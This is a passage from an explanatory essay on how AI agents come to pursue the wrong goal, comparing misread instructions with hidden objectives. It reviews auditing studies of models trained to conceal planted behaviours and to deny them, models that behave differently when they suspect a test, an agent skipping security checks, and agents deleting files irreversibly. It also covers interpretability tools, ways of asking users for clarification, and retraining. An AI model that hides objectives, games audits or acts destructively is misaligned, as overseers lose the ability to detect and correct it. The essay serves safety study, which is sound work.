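| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For low misreading rates, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misreading is roughly three divided by the rate. So 300 tests without a misreading rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.1%, a tester who stopped at 149 tests would have a 14% chance of seeing a misreading. At that rate, a system given 10,000 goals a day would misread about ten of them.

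The formula assumes independent tests, but repeated runs of the same instruction are not independent. The robot that always succeeded with "switch on the stove" almost always failed with "switch on the hot plate", and no number of runs with the first phrase would have revealed that. Suppose a system always misreads 2% of phrases and never misreads the rest. A tester who tries ten phrases 15 times each does 150 runs but has only an 18% chance of including a misread phrase.

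The tester's choice of goals matters even more. Suppose 5% of users' goals are unlike anything in training, and the system misreads 40% of those and none of the others. The overall misreading rate is then 2%, so 149 tests drawn from real requests would probably reveal the problem. Tests drawn from the training goals would not reveal it, even if there were a million of them. A tester who knew which goals were unfamiliar would need to test only six of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a misreading.

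Developers can look for misread goals by comparing possible instructions with those used in training. This narrows the search, but they won't always guess which instructions the system will misread. Few people, for example, would expect "hot plate" to be a difficult phrase.

The same formula applies to a hidden objective if p is the share of tests in which the objective shows in the system's behaviour. Some objectives affect behaviour only when a trigger is present, such as a certain kind of user. If none of the tests include the trigger, p is zero and running more of them won't reveal the objective.

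### What audits of hidden objectives have found

Researchers have measured how hard hidden objectives are to find by running auditing games, in which one team trains a model to pursue an undisclosed objective and other teams try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four auditing teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without access to them failed.

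One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that hidden objectives are much harder to find without the training data. Auditors can often find a misread instruction using only the instruction and a record of what the system did.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could run the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. They counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

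| Models and tools | Investigator's success rate |
|---|---|
| All models, chat only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% |

The investigator, Haiku 4.5, knew that every model had a planted behaviour and was allowed a generous ten guesses, so auditors of a real system might do worse. A more capable investigator might do better. Many of the behaviours are also closer to habits than to objectives, and some show up in ordinary conversation. For example, using chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

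Much of the difficulty came from training the models to conceal their hidden behaviour. Before that training, they often confessed when asked. The hardest group to investigate had learned its behaviours from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing. None of the tools raised the investigator's success with that group by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

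Auditors don't always have to think of a model's trigger themselves, because the model's own output can sometimes reveal it. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and chat alone rarely exposed this. When a different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator tested this lead and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

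Audits do not always expose hidden objectives. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models that covertly favoured one person. Fixed prompts never exposed the loyalty until the auditors knew who the person was, and even then succeeded at most 17% of the time. Checking the training data was more effective.

Tools that inspect a model's activations might reveal what it doesn't disclose in conversation. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it for models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

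Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, all stemming from a single hidden motive. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% with other tools.

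The descriptions can be wrong. In one case the tool reported that a conversation contained a phrase about a white jacket when it didn't. Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the conversation, but a false claim about a motive is much harder to check. The descriptions let the second model recover about 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares activations, not claims, so it doesn't show that a description is true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims but found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

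If the tool's descriptions are roughly right, they also support the worry that systems may behave differently in tests. In tests of whether Claude would act destructively while coding, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. A model that can tell tests from real use could conceal an objective by behaving well only in tests. Suspicion of a test can also affect honest misreadings, as when Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real company's systems were part of a simulation.

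### Predicting an objective from training

Developers know how they trained a system, and they may be able to use this to predict what it will pursue. Brown and Young built a simple model that does so for their maze agents. It gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The predicted chance that an agent reaches object A first when the maze also contains object B is

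exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 allows for the agent reaching neither. Training on a target raises the values of its colour and shape until the total approaches a fixed level, and some features gain value faster than others.

For example, suppose the level is 1.5, all values start at zero, and shapes gain value twice as fast as colours. After training on a red cross, the cross shape has a value of 1.0 and red has 0.5. The agent then trains on a red ring. Red already provides 0.5, so the ring shape and red need to gain only 1.0 between them. Two-thirds of this goes to the ring shape, which ends up at 0.67, and the rest raises red to 0.83. The agent should now slightly prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, though its latest target was a ring. A tester who knew only about the latest round of training would probably expect the opposite.

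The actual model is more complicated because training on one feature can also change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the behaviour of 298 agents. For 87.7% of the pairs of objects where an agent had a clear preference, the model correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the runs that reached neither object.

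Those percentages come from the data used to fit the model, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The effect seems small here, because the prediction error was 0.153 for training histories left out of the fitting and 0.151 for the full data. A model that gave every outcome the same probability had an error of 0.368.

These agents have no goal input, so the method predicts hidden objectives rather than misread goals. Developers could use something like it to list the objectives that a training history makes likely and test for those first. But Brown and Young describe the mazes as a toy setting, and they knew that the objects differed only in colour and shape. Nobody has a similarly short list of what a language model might have learned to pursue.

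### Reading the goal inside an agent

Reading an agent's goal from its activations could in principle reveal both misread goals and hidden objectives. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model received a grid maze as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to predict what each square contained.

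Before the model began to reason about its move, the better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It labelled the goal square correctly between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on maze size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even in the largest mazes.

The reconstructed maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures happened because the model had an inaccurate picture of the maze, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal.

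Luck could account for part of that figure. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be right on a slightly different map. Consistent with this, 88% of mistakes fitted the reconstructed map in fairly open mazes, compared with 37% in the most cluttered ones.

Even an accurate reading of the goal doesn't show that the agent is pursuing it, as with the robots that reached for the ketchup when asked for milk. To test whether the model used the information their probes had found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of text positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. Its moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer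 at once, and only at certain other positions.

The probe also read the map less accurately after the model had reasoned about its move, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. A separate probe for the model's plan predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after reasoning. But it predicted the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time at best, so a monitor based on it would give little warning of where the agent was heading.

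Probes of this kind are better suited to misread goals than to hidden objectives because they learn from labelled examples. The researchers could train a probe to find the goal square because they knew where it was, but they could not label examples of an objective they didn't know about.

### Would an agent notice that it was wrong?

An agent could make detection easier by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They took an agent that had learned to go right and put it in levels where the coin could be anywhere. Whenever it asked for help, a mentor agent that had trained on levels like these chose its next move.

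In some versions, the agent asked a mentor for help when it was unusually uncertain about what to do next. This improved its success, but most requests came at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. In other versions, it asked when a separate program judged that the game's image, or the agent's internal representation of it, looked unlike those from training. This worked better, but only about as well as asking at random, which also clearly beat asking when uncertain. Random requests probably helped because many came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

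The researchers then trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help, to test how much its performance could improve. The program that received the game's image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Both programs did far better than the earlier methods, but the second seemed to do so without using the coin's location.

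Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. If so, the agent could not have used that representation to notice that the coin had moved.

An agent with a goal input would probably need to represent more of its surroundings, since any of several objects might be the target. But it could still be confidently wrong: if someone shuffled the keys, the agent that reads "red" as the north room would detect nothing unusual in its instruction and would go north without asking for clarification.

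### When a misreading looks like success

The record of a request helps only if somebody knows independently what the user wanted. Anyone can see that an agent has brought the wrong key, but other misreadings are harder to recognise. In Friedl and colleagues' coding example, the cases that matter are the bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer will miss them when checking the answers.

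Another language model could do the checking, but it might make similar mistakes. One model approved paraphrases of robot instructions even though they changed the task. A correct restatement of the goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

A model can also reach the requested goal while behaving in ways that don't fit the request. One of Arghal and colleagues' mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When the researchers put a key on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time.

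Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The detours added just a few steps, but a test that recorded only whether the agent reached its goal would have missed them and given the model a nearly perfect score.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to misread an instruction. If a task involves 200 instructions and the agent has a 0.1% chance of misreading each one, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one misreading. Someone who looks only at the finished work may miss most of these misreadings, especially if the agent ignored a restriction and doing so left no trace in the result.

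### When a hidden objective looks like a misreading

If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, and its developers find an ambiguous phrase in the instructions, they will probably rewrite the phrase and consider the problem solved. But the agent may have had some other reason to delete the file, and then the clearer phrase might not stop it from doing something similar.

Auditors can misinterpret evidence even when they know a model has a hidden behaviour. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had access to summaries that described this directly, but mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. The evidence itself can also be misleading. A method meant to make the models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's overall success rate fell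 from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed false leads.

Looking at many errors together should help distinguish misread goals from hidden objectives. Clearer wording should make misreadings less common, while errors that come from a hidden objective are more likely to have similar results across many tasks and wordings. Similar results don't prove there is a hidden objective, though, since the robots that ignored a new instruction also kept going for the same object.

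Testers could keep the instruction fixed and change what the system stands to gain. Suppose a coding agent skips a required security check whenever the check would delay its work, however clearly the instruction is worded, but performs the check when it takes no time. The agent probably understood the instruction. A more capable agent could defeat this test by skipping the check only when the instruction was vague, so that each omission looked like an honest mistake.

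## Are misread goals easier to correct than hidden objectives?

Misread goals are usually easier to correct, because the person who gave the goal can often fix the misreading without changing the system. If a robot fails with "hot plate", the user can say "stove". A hidden objective has no wording to change, so correcting it generally takes more training, and developers have to know what to train against.

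Rewording the goal doesn't correct every misreading, though. The system may then have to ask questions, or developers may have to add a separate interpreter, retrain the part that reads instructions or, in the most demanding case, retrain the whole policy.

### Saying it differently

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) gives a clear example of how much restating an instruction can help. Some versions of LIBERO reword five of the ten instructions in its Goal group, for example to "open the middle layer of the drawer". SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded in 11 of 50 trials with the reworded instructions and in 37 of 50 with the standard ones, which it had been trained on.

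However, the user has to know which words the robot learned. A program can rewrite instructions automatically, but its rules may help one task and harm another, as adding "purple" to "eggplant" did. Rewording also does little if a policy ignores its instruction, as when the robots went for the ketchup after a clear request for milk.

### Asking before acting

A question takes up the user's time but can prevent a mistake that restating would only repair. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, designed a method for requests such as "bring me a book" when several books are in view. A vision-language model lists the candidates and their colour, size, shape and other visible features. The program then picks the feature whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most:

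IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a).

H(C) is the uncertainty about which candidate the user wants, and H(C | a) is the uncertainty expected to remain after an answer about feature a.

Suppose there are four equally likely books, two red, one blue and one white, and three of the four are large. The initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking about colour removes 1.5 bits on average and asking about size removes 0.81, so the robot asks about colour. If two features tie, it picks the one that people find easier to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people.

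The method identified the right object 88.5% of the time across 120 scenes, with one question per scene. But the researchers excluded any object that the vision-language model had failed to detect. A robot that overlooks the book you want can't offer it as an option, so the figure would probably be lower in practice.

The robot also has to realise that it should ask. *ClarEval* (2026) tested coding agents on ambiguous terms. When the agents had only one turn, their most common failure was to assume a meaning without saying so. For example, an agent might take "clean up the data" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Other agents asked questions too general to help, such as whether the user could provide more details.

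Training can make agents better at asking for clarification. An agent trained to do this in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about incomplete software tasks matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its score was still only 36.8%, so most of the difficulty remained despite the better questions.

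An agent may also misunderstand the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Before writing any code, an agent questioned a simulated client with no set limit, and another program checked the client's replies for accuracy. The researchers then made two copies of the conversation. In one copy the agent wrote the software, and in the other it answered questions about what the client had asked for.

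GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models. It scored 87.5% on the questions about the requirements, with half marks for partly correct answers, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Some of the missing 12.5 points may reflect requirements the agent never asked about rather than answers it misread. Either way, the agent evidently started work without noticing the gaps the conversation had left.

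An agent that asks questions only at the start could also miss requirements the client hasn't thought of yet. In the real conversations behind these tasks, clients often revealed requirements that their first message had left out. On average, about 31% of those came after the first quarter of the conversation.

Questions also help less with restrictions than with goals, since agents rarely ask about limits that nobody has mentioned. Huang and colleagues recommend that the programs running these agents prompt them to ask just before an action that depends on something unresolved. This seems more promising than a general instruction to ask when unsure, because an agent with a clear goal may not ask at all.

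### Putting an interpreter in front

Developers can also leave the policy alone and give the job of reading instructions to a separate model. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, did this with a robot policy that can move objects but doesn't read instructions at all:

1. The policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A second model predicts the result of each movement, and a vision-language model describes the results in words.
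3. Another vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction and estimates how likely each is to be what the user wants. It can also choose "none of the above".

The robot keeps every option whose estimated probability is above a threshold. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. The system can therefore distinguish an unclear goal from a missing skill before the robot moves.

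The researchers set the threshold using 80 examples, so that the robot would keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. That guarantee applies only if later cases resemble the examples. It is therefore weakest for unfamiliar instructions, which the robot is most likely to misread.

In a task where the robot put a cup into one of two bins, an interpreter without the threshold raised success by 45% for clear instructions but only 15% for ambiguous ones. Adding the threshold and letting the robot ask raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15%, which is at most three more successes because each condition had 20 trials.

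The method saved people work. They intervened in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. The 6% counts each question as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering the arm.

### Retraining only the reader

Arora and colleagues built the separation into the robot's policy itself. Their system, CoBoVLA, has three stages, and only the first receives the instruction:

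1. A text encoder turns each step of the instruction into six code numbers, each from 1 of 32 possible entries.
2. A planner combines those numbers with camera images and chooses a sequence of movement codes, which stand for short motions such as reaching forward or closing the gripper.
3. An actor turns the movement codes into motor commands.

For example, "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" becomes 16 16 16 27 16 16, and "put the bowl on the plate" becomes 13 13 13 27 13 13. If two wordings produce the same numbers, the rest of the system can't distinguish them.

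The researchers had a language model write 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions to teach the first stage which wordings mean the same thing. During training, the codes for one paraphrase had to predict the codes for another with the same meaning. This required no new robot demonstrations.

They then tested the system on LIBERO-Para's 4,092 paraphrases, which it had not seen in training. It succeeded on 81.1% of them, compared with 91.4% of trials with the standard instructions. The codes show where the difference came from:

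| Codes from the first stage | Paraphrases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Correct, plus an unneeded second step | 35 | 100% |
| Those of another of the ten tasks | 181 | 0% |
| Those of none of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |

In 175 of the 181 cases in the third row, the robot followed a plan for the wrong task. When a paraphrase of the cabinet instruction replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", the first stage read it as "put the bowl on the plate" in 32 of 34 cases. These plans are much better evidence of misread goals than a low success rate, because they show which goal replaced the intended one.

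Such clear substitutions made up fewer than a quarter of the 772 failures. In another 280, the codes matched none of the ten tasks, so the first stage had failed without choosing a different practised goal. In 90, the codes were correct but the robot's plan looked most like one for another task. In the remaining 221, the robot had a suitable plan but failed to carry it out.

In those 90 cases, the robot understood the request but planned something else, so better reading can't fix them. About half came from one task, putting cream cheese in a bowl. An engineer who looked only at the first stage would correctly conclude that the robot had understood the request, but would miss the error in its plan.

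Fixing the reading would remove most of the gap between paraphrases and standard instructions. When the researchers substituted the results for the corresponding standard instructions for those of all 633 paraphrases that had imperfect codes, overall success rose to 91.3%. Retraining the first stage takes about an hour on a laptop to learn the set of codes and about five minutes to train the encoder to use them. The researchers didn't use retraining to correct the "sideboard" error, so they haven't shown that the repair would leave other readings intact.

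The codes show only part of what the system understands. The number 13 goes with the plate when the object is a bowl, but with the rack when it is a wine bottle. People can interpret the codes because they can compare them with a list of ten tasks. With thousands of possible goals, an unfamiliar combination might be no easier to interpret than an ordinary network's activations.

The small number of tasks limits the result in another way. Arora and colleagues point out that a program could match each paraphrase to the nearest of the ten original instructions and pass that instruction to an existing policy. They didn't test this simpler method, and they ran all their trials in simulation.

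Two-step instructions were a harder test, because the robot had no demonstrations of two tasks in sequence. The first stage read both steps correctly in 138 of 160 trials, and the robot completed both steps in 78. Of the 82 failures, 18 began with a reading error. In 22 of the failures, the robot undid the first step while attempting the second, often by closing a drawer it had just opened. Rewording the request would not have prevented those 22 failures.

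### Retraining the whole policy

Arora and colleagues also trained SmolVLA further on their paraphrases, adjusting both the part that handles language and the part that produces movements. On a sample of 200 paraphrases, its success rate rose from 8% to 36.5%, compared with 78.5% for CoBoVLA. But SmolVLA's success rate with standard instructions fell from 83% to 67%.

The comparison favours separating language from movement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because CoBoVLA's planner was also trained on situations that arose from its own mistakes, while SmolVLA was not. Retraining a whole policy can also work. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, further training on varied wording removed nearly all of the original OpenVLA's 38-point loss on one group of tasks, though those paraphrases kept the objects' names.

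Retraining the policy may be the only option when the fault is outside the reader. The robots that followed the scene instead of the instruction needed demonstrations in which the same scene required different actions, or a different training objective, such as LangForce's.

Jan Leike proposes a more general remedy in *What is inner alignment?*. When a system meets new kinds of task, developers retrain it on those tasks with a reward function they trust. If a robot misread instructions in a hospital kitchen, they would collect requests from that kitchen, score whether the robot did what the staff wanted, and train it on the scores. Leike argues that this reduces the problem of a wrongly learned goal to problems that developers have to solve anyway.

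They need a reliable way to judge the system's behaviour on the new tasks. They also have to detect that the tasks have changed, which is difficult if the system's model of the world leaves out the relevant feature. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the system has to avoid dangerous actions while it is still learning.

If the reward function is a learned model of human judgements, developers have to keep updating it, or the system may learn to exploit the model's errors. Leike warns that a system could change its users' requests faster than developers update the reward model.

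### Does retraining remove a hidden objective?

Leike's remedy doesn't depend on whether the wrong goal came from a misread input or was set during training. Developers who know about a hidden objective can also create situations where it leads to bad results and train on those. Placing the coin at random in a few of CoinRun's training levels worked in a similar way, but it mostly prevented agents from learning the wrong goal, which may be easier than removing one they have already learned.

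Brown and Young's 2026 maze experiments come closer to testing whether an old preference can be removed. Their agents kept old preferences after training on a second target, but that training never penalised them for favouring the first one. Further training can therefore leave an old preference in place if it doesn't penalise the agent for acting on it.

Training can also remove the signs of an objective without removing the objective. *AuditBench* did this by training models not to confess to their planted behaviours. A developer who penalised a model for revealing an unwanted aim could get a similar result by accident.

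An objective that rarely affects behaviour is especially hard to train away. Suppose a system misbehaves only when a certain trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 training situations. If each situation is scored from 0 to 100, the misbehaviour can lower the average score by at most 0.1 points, so training that stops within a point of the best score may leave it untouched. If developers know the trigger, they can include it in half the training situations, so that the misbehaviour can lower the average score by up to 50 points.

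A misread phrase can be as rare as the trigger for a hidden objective, but once somebody notices the failure, developers can find the phrase in the log, write a thousand variations of it, and train the system on those. With a hidden objective, they may know that the system did something wrong without knowing what triggered it.

The correction of a misread goal is also easier to check, because testers can try the phrase, its paraphrases and a few similar requests. A system that stops showing a hidden objective may have lost it or learned when to conceal it, and audits often miss planted behaviours even when the auditor knows that one is there.

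### How exact does the reading have to be?

A proposal called "do what I mean and check" would make confirmation part of the system's goal. The system works out what its user probably meant, describes its plan and waits for approval before doing anything with major side effects. A good employee asked to prepare an unfamiliar report does the same, saying which figures it will include, where they will come from and when it will be ready.

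Supporters think a system that receives its goals at runtime could help people correct it. People could ask how it understands an instruction, find the mistakes and retrain it, which would make its answers more reliable in the next round. Supporters expect this to work best if AI improves gradually, so that people have time to find mistakes before the system becomes too powerful to stop. But the system must already be trying to follow instructions, because one with a hidden objective could describe a harmless plan and carry out a different one.

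Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that a system can follow instructions safely without having exactly the right motivations. He imagines two AIs that refuse to lie, one because it cares about honesty and the other because it cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

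Carlsmith compares this to recognising pictures of cats. An image classifier can have a strange concept of a cat and still label most new photographs correctly. Searching for the most catlike image is much more likely to go wrong, because the search will find any flaw in the concept. He thinks refusing harmful actions is more like labelling photographs, while pursuing a long-term goal as hard as possible is more like the search. Such a search can magnify a small error, as happened with the agent that prepared forever because its learned reward function slightly overvalued preparation.

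The argument is persuasive about everyday limits, since agents usually respect a restriction that the user has stated clearly. It is weaker for an agent that works hard towards a distant result. Carlsmith accepts that such an agent may find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover, or may give the rules too little weight. He also treats an AI that behaves well in training in order to mislead its developers as a separate problem, which his argument doesn't solve.

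Tolerance for error does not mean that any error rate is acceptable. Carlsmith says that an AI capable of destroying the world would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier. But he argues that an imperfect AI is not necessarily a catastrophic one, and that people who predict catastrophe need to show how imperfection would lead to it.

### When the correction is misread too

A correction is another instruction, so the system processes it with the same encoder that misread the first one. CoBoVLA's errors on the two cabinet-top tasks often involved paraphrases that replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", "hutch" or "cupboard". A user who said "sideboard", saw the robot fail and tried "cupboard" might therefore fail again. A second attempt helps much less if the same gap in training affects both words.

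The same problem limits automatic checkers. Suppose a system misreads 5% of its goals and a second model checks each reading before the system acts. If the checker's mistakes are independent and it catches 90% of misreadings, the rate falls to

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

Now suppose the checker shares the misreading in 80% of those cases and so approves it. It still catches 90% of the rest. The rate becomes

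0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 4.1%.

Adding another checker of the same kind barely helps, because the shared errors alone keep the rate at 4%. If the checkers were independent, the second would cut the rate from 0.5% to 0.05%.

The 80% figure is not an estimate, but the two models seem likely to share some mistakes if they learned from similar text. Shared mistakes also affect one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He suggests that if a few copies of an AI misbehave on strange inputs, people could use the many other copies to deal with them. That should work if the other copies receive ordinary inputs, but if they have to judge the same strange instruction, they may all make the same mistake.

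A person is a more independent checker, if the system describes what its plan will do. An agent that has taken "archive" to mean "delete" can honestly report that it is about to archive last year's invoices, and the office manager will approve. If it reports that it is about to permanently delete 214 files, she will probably stop it.

People can also correct some systems without going through the component that interprets their goals. A stop button works even if a robot understands language badly. In CoBoVLA, an engineer could in principle replace the code for the plate with the code for the cabinet. These options also help with hidden objectives, unless the system works to prevent people from using them.

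Correction doesn't help much after an irreversible action. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, a clearer instruction won't recover it and will only protect other files. Agents don't reliably slow down before such actions, as Ji and colleagues found with coding agents.

For those actions, even a confident agent should often ask. If there is a 5% chance that it has misread the goal, and the answer would make clear what the user meant, asking is worthwhile whenever the mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as the interruption. Losing a year of invoices is easily that bad, while fetching the wrong key usually isn't. Developers can also change the action, for example by having the agent move files to a folder it can't empty instead of deleting them, so that the user still has time to notice a mistake and restate the goal.
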